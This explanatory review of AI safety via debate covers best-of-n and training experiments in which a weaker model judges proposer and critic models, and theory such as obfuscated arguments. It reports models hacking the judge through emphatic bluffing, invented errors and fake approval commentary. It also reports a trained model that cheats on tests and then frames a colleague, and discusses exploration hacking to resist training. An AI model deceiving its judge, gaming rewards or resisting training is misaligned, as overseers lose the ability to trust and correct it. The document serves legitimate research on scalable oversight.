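Earlier studies had used best-of-N to find persuasive speeches, but they chose each speech without testing it against real replies, and they measured judge accuracy. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment used repeated sampling to score each solution against many actual critiques, and they measured proposer accuracy.

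### A tree of possible debates

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, forming a tree of 50,000 complete debates. The prompts did not allow the critic to concede that a solution was right or the proposer to concede that it was wrong.

A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiments, judged every debate by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score came from the probabilities the judge gave to the two words:

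score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step). To leave room for improvement, the team picked questions that Sonnet answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. They also tried two other debater models and two other judges.

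Generating the debaters' text cost about $500 per question and judging it cost about $3, so 28 questions would cost roughly $14,000. That is cheap compared with training a frontier model, but a short training run on a small open model can cost less than a single tree.

Arcadia Alignment evaluates the tree from the inside out:

1. For each critique, favour the rebuttals that leave the solution with the highest score.
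2. For each solution, favour the critiques that leave it with the lowest score, and take the expected score as the solution's value.
3. Favour the solutions with the highest values.
4. Use the answer key to calculate how often the selected solution is right.

The judge never sees the answer key. Once the tree exists, the researchers can vary the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately without generating more text.

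### How strongly best-of-n selects

"Favour" has an exact meaning here. Best-of-n draws n solutions from a pool of N, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. Give the lowest-scoring solution rank 1 and the highest rank N. The chance of selecting the solution with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or worse. The second is the chance that every draw ranks worse than r, in which case the solution was never drawn. With N = 4 and n = 2, the chances of selecting each solution, from best to worst, are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. With n = 10, the best of the four is selected 94% of the time. In the experiment's pools of 50, best-of-10 selects the top solution 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one lucky sample.

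In a large pool, the chance is approximately proportional to (r/N)ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the highest scorers more weight as n grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that best-of-n makes bad behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Selection can therefore be harmful even when the judge is right about most solutions, if the few it overrates get the highest scores.

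The invented example below shows how a critic can help. Two of the four solutions are right, but the judge scores a wrong one highest. Each solution has two critiques, and a best-of-2 critic picks the more damaging one three quarters of the time.

| Solution | Judge's score, no critic | Scores after each critique | Average score | Expected score, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.60 and 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
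| B (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D (right) | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Proposer accuracy, best-of-2 | 37.5% | – | 50% | 50% |

Without a critic, selection lowers the proposer's accuracy from 50%, the accuracy of a random pick, to 37.5%. Adding critiques lowers A's score the most, so A drops to third place and accuracy returns to 50%. Choosing harsher critiques lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so accuracy stays at 50%.

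### What selection did to accuracy

When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the puzzles rose by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often but was right less often, so judge hacking occurred even without training.

Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and proofs, where the proposer won less often and was right more often. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. On proofs, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, so the judge seems to have believed defences of faulty proofs.

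Debate also uses more computation than a single answer, so the gains might have come from the extra text alone. To control for this, the team let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

The general pattern held in a second set of 30 questions, which the team chose at random from those that Sonnet got right at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. The samples are still small, and the team did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

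### Harsher critiques made little difference

The debate proposal depends on both the critic and the proposer getting better. But selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to overall proposer accuracy compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. Selecting the proposer's best rebuttals made no detectable difference either.

The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because harsher selection relies on fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier just as any effect should become larger. On programming with rebuttals, optimising the critic seemed to help a little, but the error bars were too wide to be sure. Arcadia Alignment considers the question open, adding that the critic may have had little left to fix because the proposer was not yet exploiting debates with an ordinary critic.

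The "ordinary" critic was also stronger than its name suggests, because the calculation averages each solution's score over all 50 of its critiques. A follow-up analysis in the discussion below the post found that this averaging had a large effect and that choosing harsher critiques had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. In training, a proposer might face only one critique per attempt, which would make its reward much noisier.

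On the programming problems, a stronger critic seemed to help when it could find an input on which the program fails. Optimisation raised accuracy on five of the ten problems by favouring critiques that found such an input, and lowered it on another because even the best critiques couldn't find one.

One of the five is about a random walk on a tree with N arms of length M. The program must calculate how many steps the walker needs, on average, to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried two arms of length 1, calculated the true answer as 6, and found that the formula also gives 6. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same case, calculated 4, and declared the formula wrong, and the score fell to 0. The true answer is 5: one step out, one step back and, on average,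 three more to reach the other arm. The second critic was right that the formula fails, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge rejected the solution anyway. The judge might also have rejected a correct program if a critic had invented a counterexample.

### How much carries over to training

The main support for using best-of-n as a substitute comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large model's scores as the true scores and optimised answers against smaller models that imitated it, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. The relation between the two scores was similar, but reinforcement learning initially gained less true score for the same rise in the smaller model's score and eventually reached a higher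 peak.

Arcadia Alignment infers that the direction of the curve, whether accuracy rises or falls as the proposer wins more, is more likely to hold under training than the level of accuracy. The team concedes that the comparison is less straightforward with two players, since Gao and colleagues' setup had no critic.

#### Rare behaviour

Best-of-n stays close to the starting model. The usual measure of how far a model's outputs have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is

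KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence from selecting the best of n arguments is 1.4 for n = 10 and only about 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn that divergence is a poor way to compare selection with reinforcement learning, because training also changes a model in ways that don't affect its score.

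Best-of-n can make a behaviour at most n times as common. If a critic uses some trick once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-10 can raise that to no more than once in 1,000, however well the trick works, and a pool of 50 critiques probably won't contain it. But training could reinforce the trick whenever it appeared, until the critic used it constantly.

How much this matters depends on whether training mainly makes existing behaviour more common or creates new behaviour. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a fundamental debate about reinforcement learning, and argues that training creates new abilities. The answer may vary by task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that in mathematics, 100 to 1,000 samples per question are enough to cancel the advantage of reinforcement learning. For programs that draw pictures, it estimates that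 this would take a million or more. The estimate is extrapolated from far fewer samples, but it is well beyond the size of any practical tree of debates.

#### Habits that spread across questions

Best-of-n treats each question separately, so the proposer, unlike a trained model, can't learn to reuse a phrase that fooled the judge on an earlier question.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning on true answers raised a small model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model began nearly every answer with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word, with no other change, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a gain about a third as large as that from training. This habit was useful, but training on a judge's verdicts could teach a model a misleading one.

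Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of their usual mathematics questions. When the reward was based on true answers, it was much lower on new questions than on the training questions, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics, possibly because the judge makes the same mistakes on many questions. Best-of-n gives tricks no such advantage over sound solutions, because both have to turn up in the same pool, so it probably understates judge hacking.

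#### Judges and debaters that reason

The judge in the main experiments had to answer in one word, without reasoning first as a realistic training judge would. Sampling a reasoning judge eight times per debate gives only nine possible scores, so many of the 50 solutions would tie, and a full tree would need 400,000 judgements per question. Arcadia Alignment tried this kind of judge on the programming problems. The judge did better without a critic, but the conclusions about optimising critics and rebuttals didn't change. The team has not reported the same check for puzzles or proofs.

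The team also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which probably made the judge suspicious. A critic that could reason privately before writing might gain more from optimisation.

#### Fixed critics

Full training results so far suggest, by contrast, that the critic does need to improve. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, a proposer trained against a frozen critic did no better than one trained against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They consider it essential to train the critic along with the proposer.

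Both results could be correct. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together form a fixed scoring system, which a proposer can learn to exploit. Over thousands of training steps, the proposer may find blind spots in the critic that best-of-10 selection misses. In their own account of the work, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. But the evidence from frozen critics comes only from a brief report of preliminary runs. A direct test would use the same models, judge and questions for both methods, and check whether an ordinary critic that withstands best-of-10 fails later in training.

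## Training models by debate with a weaker model as judge

Two projects in 2026 trained the proposer and critic together, both on mathematics problems. The frozen-critic runs were a side test in one of them. A team in MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, reported its results in July. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported theirs in August, using more capable models and more runs.

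Earlier teams that trained models to debate, such as Arnesen and colleagues, assigned each debater an answer and measured the judge's accuracy. Both 2026 teams instead let the proposer write its own solution and measured the proposer's accuracy.

### The training loop

Both teams used self-play, with a different prompt for each role. The loop has five steps:

1. The proposer reads a problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
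2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge, usually a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer earns a reward if the judge accepts the answer, and the critic earns one if the judge rejects it.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debaters' weights so that solutions and critiques that earned more than comparable attempts become more likely.

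The judge's weights never change. The true answers play no part in the reward, and the researchers use them only to measure progress.

Kenton and colleagues ask the judge for eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward is the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

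"Comparable attempts" means attempts at the same task. The MATS team ran eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its eight rewards, then did the same for the critic. Kenton and colleagues train one turn at a time. To train the critic, they fix one solution and sample several critiques of it. To train the proposer, they sample several solutions and pair each one with a single new critique, so a solution's reward is noisier than its score in Arcadia Alignment's trees.

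### Better answers, worse verdicts

The MATS team used the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the short debate format, the critic replied once to the solution. In the long format, the proposer could then defend its solution before the critic gave a final response. The team compared both formats with training on true answers, which it expected to work best, and with consultancy, which it expected to work worst.

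The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems rose in all four runs, and both debate formats finished between the floor and the ceiling. When the team used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, the four results no longer differed clearly. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

In the long format, however, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it had found a mistake. It had also learned to agree with the solution at first and turn against it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge's accuracy declined in a similar way, but more slowly.

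The MATS team attributes this failure to two of the rules. The critic is rewarded only for rejections, not for honesty, and it always speaks last. Possible fixes include penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is empty, and having both sides write closing statements simultaneously. The team doesn't know whether such changes would make the game robust or lead to subtler failures.

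These results come from a single random seed. At the team's estimate of $250 per run, repeating all four conditions three times would have cost about $3,000. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may have favoured debate. It did not test a fixed critic. The ordering of the four runs is encouraging but weak evidence that training the critic helped.

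### How a harsh judge can still teach

It may seem odd that the proposer improved while its judge got worse. But training only requires right answers to earn more than wrong ones. Let q be the share of the proposer's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

proposer's average reward = qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

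judge accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

If a is larger than b, the proposer earns more by being right more often. Judge accuracy can still be very low, because it depends mainly on a when most answers are right.

Suppose 80% of the answers are right, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 10% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 verdicts, 8 correctly accept a right answer and 19.6 correctly reject a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is about 28%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random. Yet right answers earn an average reward of 0.10, and wrong ones 0.02. Subtracting the overall average of 0.084 leaves +0.016 for right answers and −0.064 for wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers.

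The training signal is much weaker than it could be, though. Its strength depends on a − b, which is 0.08 here but would be 0.80 for a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The proposer would also learn nothing from many problems. If the judge gives a single yes-or-no verdict on each of eight independent attempts, it rejects all eight about half the time, and then the verdicts don't distinguish between them. A critic that wins every debate reduces both a and b to zero, which leaves the proposer with no signal.

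A proposer can also increase its reward by changing how it writes. When it can't solve a problem, its most convincing wrong solution will get the highest reward, and training will reinforce whatever made that solution convincing. This can happen even if correct solutions get more reward on average across all problems.

Judge hacking by the proposer is therefore more harmful than judge hacking by the critic, which slows learning but does not by itself teach errors. The critic hacked the judge in the MATS run, and the proposer did so in the DeepMind experiment once there was no critic.

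### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The debating model was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon became more accurate.

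| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate's share of the distance between floor and ceiling, calculated from the unrounded figures, is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

This percentage is uncertain, partly because the ceiling comes from a single run. It would fall to 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

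The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would probably train too long and end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests.

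The decline occurred because the proposer, trained without a critic, learned to use unjustified shortcuts, an authoritative tone, and commentary made to look like approval from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer assumed that letter 9 would be the first letter typed after lunch, counted the 2⁷ possible sets of earlier letters still on the pile, and confidently answered 128. The judge accepted the assumption. But the secretary might already have typed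 letter 9, or the boss might deliver it at any point in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

A critique from a debate run shows how an opponent can help. The problem concerned three positive numbers whose product is 1, and whose sum and the sum of whose reciprocals add up to 8. The proposer had to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. It took the smallest possible first sum to be about 3.62 and answered 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers satisfying the conditions have that sum. The judge ruled against the solution. (The true minimum is about 15.97, so the judge could hardly have noticed the mistake from the size of the answer.)

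### Was the training simply slower?

Debate took longer to reach its peak. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. A proposer that changes more slowly will also take longer to learn to fool the judge, so slower training may account for part of debate's stability. A baseline at the lower learning rate would test this, but the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds.

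Slowness is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers matched proposers and critics from each stage of training against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. The proposer improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, while the critic improved for only about the first quarter. After that, neither side made consistent progress, which looks more like a balance than slow progress toward an exploit. The matches also showed no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had warned about.

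The critic may have stopped improving too early. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper on debates between unequal roles, recommends updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against close to the best available reply. Kenton and colleagues split their training about evenly between the two roles. The recommendation does not guarantee success. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the kind of game the theoretical paper proposes and reported that it failed.

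### Keeping the critic in check

The DeepMind result depends on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without the limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. The researchers also report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The formula predicts this when a and b both approach zero.

Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward if it went over. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could still reason privately at length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict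 the players. They also acknowledge that some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic's instructions had much less effect than the word limit. One prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts. They often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when they pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and quibbled over the wording of the problem.

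The table compares the two projects.

| | MATS team | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder questions from MATH | Contest problems, similar to the Invitational Examination |
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge in the main comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Length limit | 768 tokens for each piece of text a debater wrote | 50 to 150 words for the visible critique |
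| Runs | One seed | Four debate runs, three baseline runs |
| Proposer accuracy | Rose, to between consultancy and training on true answers | Rose to 74.7% and stayed near it |
| Judge | Increasingly rejected correct solutions | Correlation with the truth held up for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the model the MATS team started with. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the team's problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team restricted the length of the model's reasoning, which made it artificially weak. In their own experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The word limit and the stronger judge are also plausible reasons for the contrast. Since all of these differed at once, we can't tell from the comparison which one kept the judge reliable.

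Other ways of restraining the players did worse. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to fool it faster than in the baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer divide its solution into short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to a steeper decline. In preliminary debates that could end in a draw, training did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working as models improve, more so than retraining the judge during training or limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point, but they tested neither alternative. Training the judge had helped in Radhakrishnan's earlier project, though it requires some questions with known answers.

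Developers can also reward the critic only for objections that something other than the judge confirms. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic identifies a specific requirement that it predicts the answer will fail, such as a test case for a program, and an outside validator checks whether the answer fails it. An unfounded objection therefore earns no reward, however forceful its wording. This should remove much of the incentive for judge hacking, but it requires a reliable way to check each objection, which developers lack on the questions that debate is meant for.

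### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool this judge faster than it had fooled the standard one. Adding a critique helped, and letting the proposer answer it helped further. The judge's correlation with the truth and the proposer's accuracy also improved at each step.

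With the extra turn, training with the weak judge made the proposer nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. This is one of the few results in which a reply helped. The extra turn made no difference with the standard judge, which already did well without it, and it added little in most of the experiments with untrained debaters. Replies may matter mainly when the judge can't assess a critique by itself.

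The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging than this result. The critic bluffed, often by misquoting the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded with accusations and emphatic formatting. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides.

The weak judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the standard judge's. With the extra turn, it declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with a critique alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level, although a low level slows learning. This fits the argument about harsh judges, since a model can learn from a weak signal as long as it stays positively correlated with the truth. However, with three turns to train, only about a third of the training examples update the opening solution, compared with half with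 two turns. Slower training could therefore also explain part of the extra turn's advantage.

### Instructions to mislead

To test whether the reward could overcome a bad starting point, the researchers instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt, but training raised it to about the same peak. By then the proposer was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the proposer could win more easily by solving a problem correctly than by defending a false answer.

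Accuracy also recovered in the baseline, so most of this effect did not depend on the critic. As before, debate raised peak accuracy and delayed exploitation of the judge.

In another run, with the weakened judge, both debaters had instructions to mislead. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and the judge often accepted them. Training never corrected this, because the critic received the same reward for convincing the judge with an invented error as with a real one. The judge's verdicts became worse than with a normally prompted critic, yet the proposer's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level. This is a second case in which answers improved even though the critic was misleading the judge, this time with different models and problems.

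The researchers call prompting a mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction has no reason to resist the training that makes it stop, but a model with its own goals might resist, for example by avoiding the successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and their safety argument for debate requires evidence that it isn't happening. They suggest holding the proposer fixed while continuing to train the critic, then checking whether the proposer's reward falls, which would fit this experiment well.

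### Teaching the critic with true answers

The critic may have plateaued early because it couldn't find more mistakes or because finding them didn't help it win. Kenton and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by training only the critic, using true answers and solutions from a fixed model.

In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other version, it earned a reward only if it led the judge to the correct verdict, which meant defending right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones, and it improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

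Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers. The DeepMind result suggests that this advantage may be hard to use with some judges, even when training rewards only correct verdicts. That difficulty may also explain why the critic in the main experiment turned to quibbles and emphasis, if these swayed the judge more easily than sound arguments did.

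Grading by the final answer made mathematics an awkward test for Elasky and colleagues' critic models, and it also makes the judge's work harder. A solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, so even after the critic exposes such a step, the judge would have to solve the problem itself to be sure that the answer is wrong. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work, so it might be better suited to a task in which any serious flaw makes the answer wrong.

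### Whether the critic needs to be honest

In the post that accompanies the paper, the DeepMind researchers argue that the critic's honesty is largely unimportant, because only the proposer's first response matters after training. They want the critic to act like a determined defence lawyer and make the strongest available case, whatever the facts. In their view, training succeeds if the proposer learns to write solutions that are correct and clear enough to withstand the critic's arguments, even when the critic lies. Both projects offer some support for this view, since the proposer improved against critics that were often misleading.

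But the same researchers were not satisfied with their critic, which mixed real objections with capital letters and demands that the judge rule in its favour. They say that this doesn't inspire confidence, and worry that the word limit needed to contain this behaviour may also suppress important objections, so a subtle error in the proposer's solution could go unpunished.

Buhl and colleagues set a stricter standard. Their safety argument calls for a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, so that training moves the whole system towards honesty. The DeepMind game doesn't meet this standard, because its critic gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a right one. The DeepMind researchers also mention running full debates after training to catch bad behaviour. A dishonest critic would be a problem there too, because a critic that objects to everything gives little warning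 when something is actually wrong.

Another worry is that the proposer and critic share the same weights, so the model users receive has spent half its training learning to win as a critic, sometimes by deception. The different prompt may confine these habits to the critic's role, but other experiments suggest that bad habits can spread.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that the model could earn its reward only by cheating. In runs where it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, such as one where it could gain by framing a human colleague for misconduct. Its behaviour did not change in this way in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its behaviour elsewhere stayed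 close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Changing the prompt this way may not be a dependable remedy, since they cite another team that found no measurable benefit from it.

If this carries over to debate, the honest-broker prompt could be the riskier of the two DeepMind prompts. It told the critic that misleading the judge was a failure of its role, and the reward then taught the critic to disregard that instruction. Training would teach the critic less disobedience if the prompt openly asked for the case against the solution. Training the two roles as separate models would avoid the problem more directly and keep what the critic learned out of the model that users receive, but it would take twice the memory.

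The DeepMind researchers see preventing this kind of spread as the main reason to use debate, because a proposer that can't gain by fooling its judge has less opportunity to learn that cheating is rewarded. Their results support this claim about the proposer. They did not test how the trained model behaves outside mathematics, so debate may prevent the model from learning to cheat as the proposer while still teaching it to cheat in the other role.

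## Testing the claims made by debate theory

Debate theorems concern whether an honest debater has a strategy that beats any opponent of a certain kind on a certain class of problems. Training experiments show what particular models learned by debating particular opponents, so a change in average judge accuracy can't confirm or refute such a theorem. Accuracy may rise only because the dishonest debaters were poor liars, and it may fall because the honest debaters missed the winning strategy or because the questions were outside that class.

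In an invented example, a judge sides with the honest debater 80% of the time when both debaters are prompted models. The figure drops to 45% after the experimenter trains only the dishonest debater, then recovers to 70% after the honest debater gets the same amount of training. An experimenter would report that debate works if the study stopped at the first measurement, or that it fails if the study stopped at the second. The third figure is the best test of the theory, provided that neither debater could still improve.

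Three measurements would bear on whether a theorem applies to real models:

- how often honesty beats dishonesty when both sides have had equal training;
- whether honesty keeps its lead against a best-responding opponent, meaning one trained against this particular debater until it stops improving;
- how much computing the honest side needs in order to win, compared with the liar.

The original PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address how much computing a debate takes. Later theoretical work has focused on this gap, which turned out to matter in debates between people.

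### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about hard physics problems. The team hired judges online who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters kept finding loopholes, which the team closed by changing the rules. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous phrase and later choose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

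The team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument with very few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers but doesn't reveal these factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and asserts that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false but would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. After 20 splits, the chance that the honest debater has chosen the range containing a given factor every time is about one in a million.

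In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, Bob could always point to the false half because he could count the primes in it. Here he is just as sure that Alice is wrong, but he can't point to the false half.

The honest debater could present a proof that the test is reliable, but the dishonest debater can reply that some step must be wrong, without knowing which. The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims the other's contains an error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and almost every step in the dishonest one is too.

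Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find any errors is stronger evidence that there are none. They were more worried about the physics problems, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

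In formal logic, their method lets a debater defend a false claim F by picking an unrelated statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each assertion again using a fresh statement. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and an honest expert can only say that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

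Honest arguments can look much the same. One of their honest physics arguments had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater, which is hard for a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano published worked examples but no win rates, so their work is evidence that obfuscated arguments exist, but not of how often they win. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Still, their conclusion has shaped the theory since. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition.

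### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with the problem by making the debater write out every step. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question. Some of its steps may call for human judgement.
2. Alice carries out the procedure and records each step.
3. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, if there is one.
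4. The judge checks only that step.

Bob has a wrong step to name only if Alice is dishonest. Her record must then contain a mistake, which he can find by carrying out the procedure himself. This takes him little more computation than solving the problem honestly, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of steps the judge checks doesn't grow with the length of the record. Obfuscation fails because a debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write down every attempted division.

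People disagree about matters of judgement, so a second version lets Alice state how likely a person is to answer yes. In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with her prediction.

This version only works if small errors in the predicted answers can't add up to a large one. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². It doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

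The bigger limitation is that doubly-efficient debate requires a written record that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this record may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. The method can't help in such cases, which are among those the 2018 proposal was meant to cover.

Reading time need not be an obstacle for the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. They prove that log(s) + 3 bits are enough for any function that a circuit of size s can compute, or about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. The result limits how much the judge must read but not how much the debaters must compute, so it does not help with the obfuscation problem.

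### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, goes back to exploring a single path through the argument but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to state how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the game as follows:

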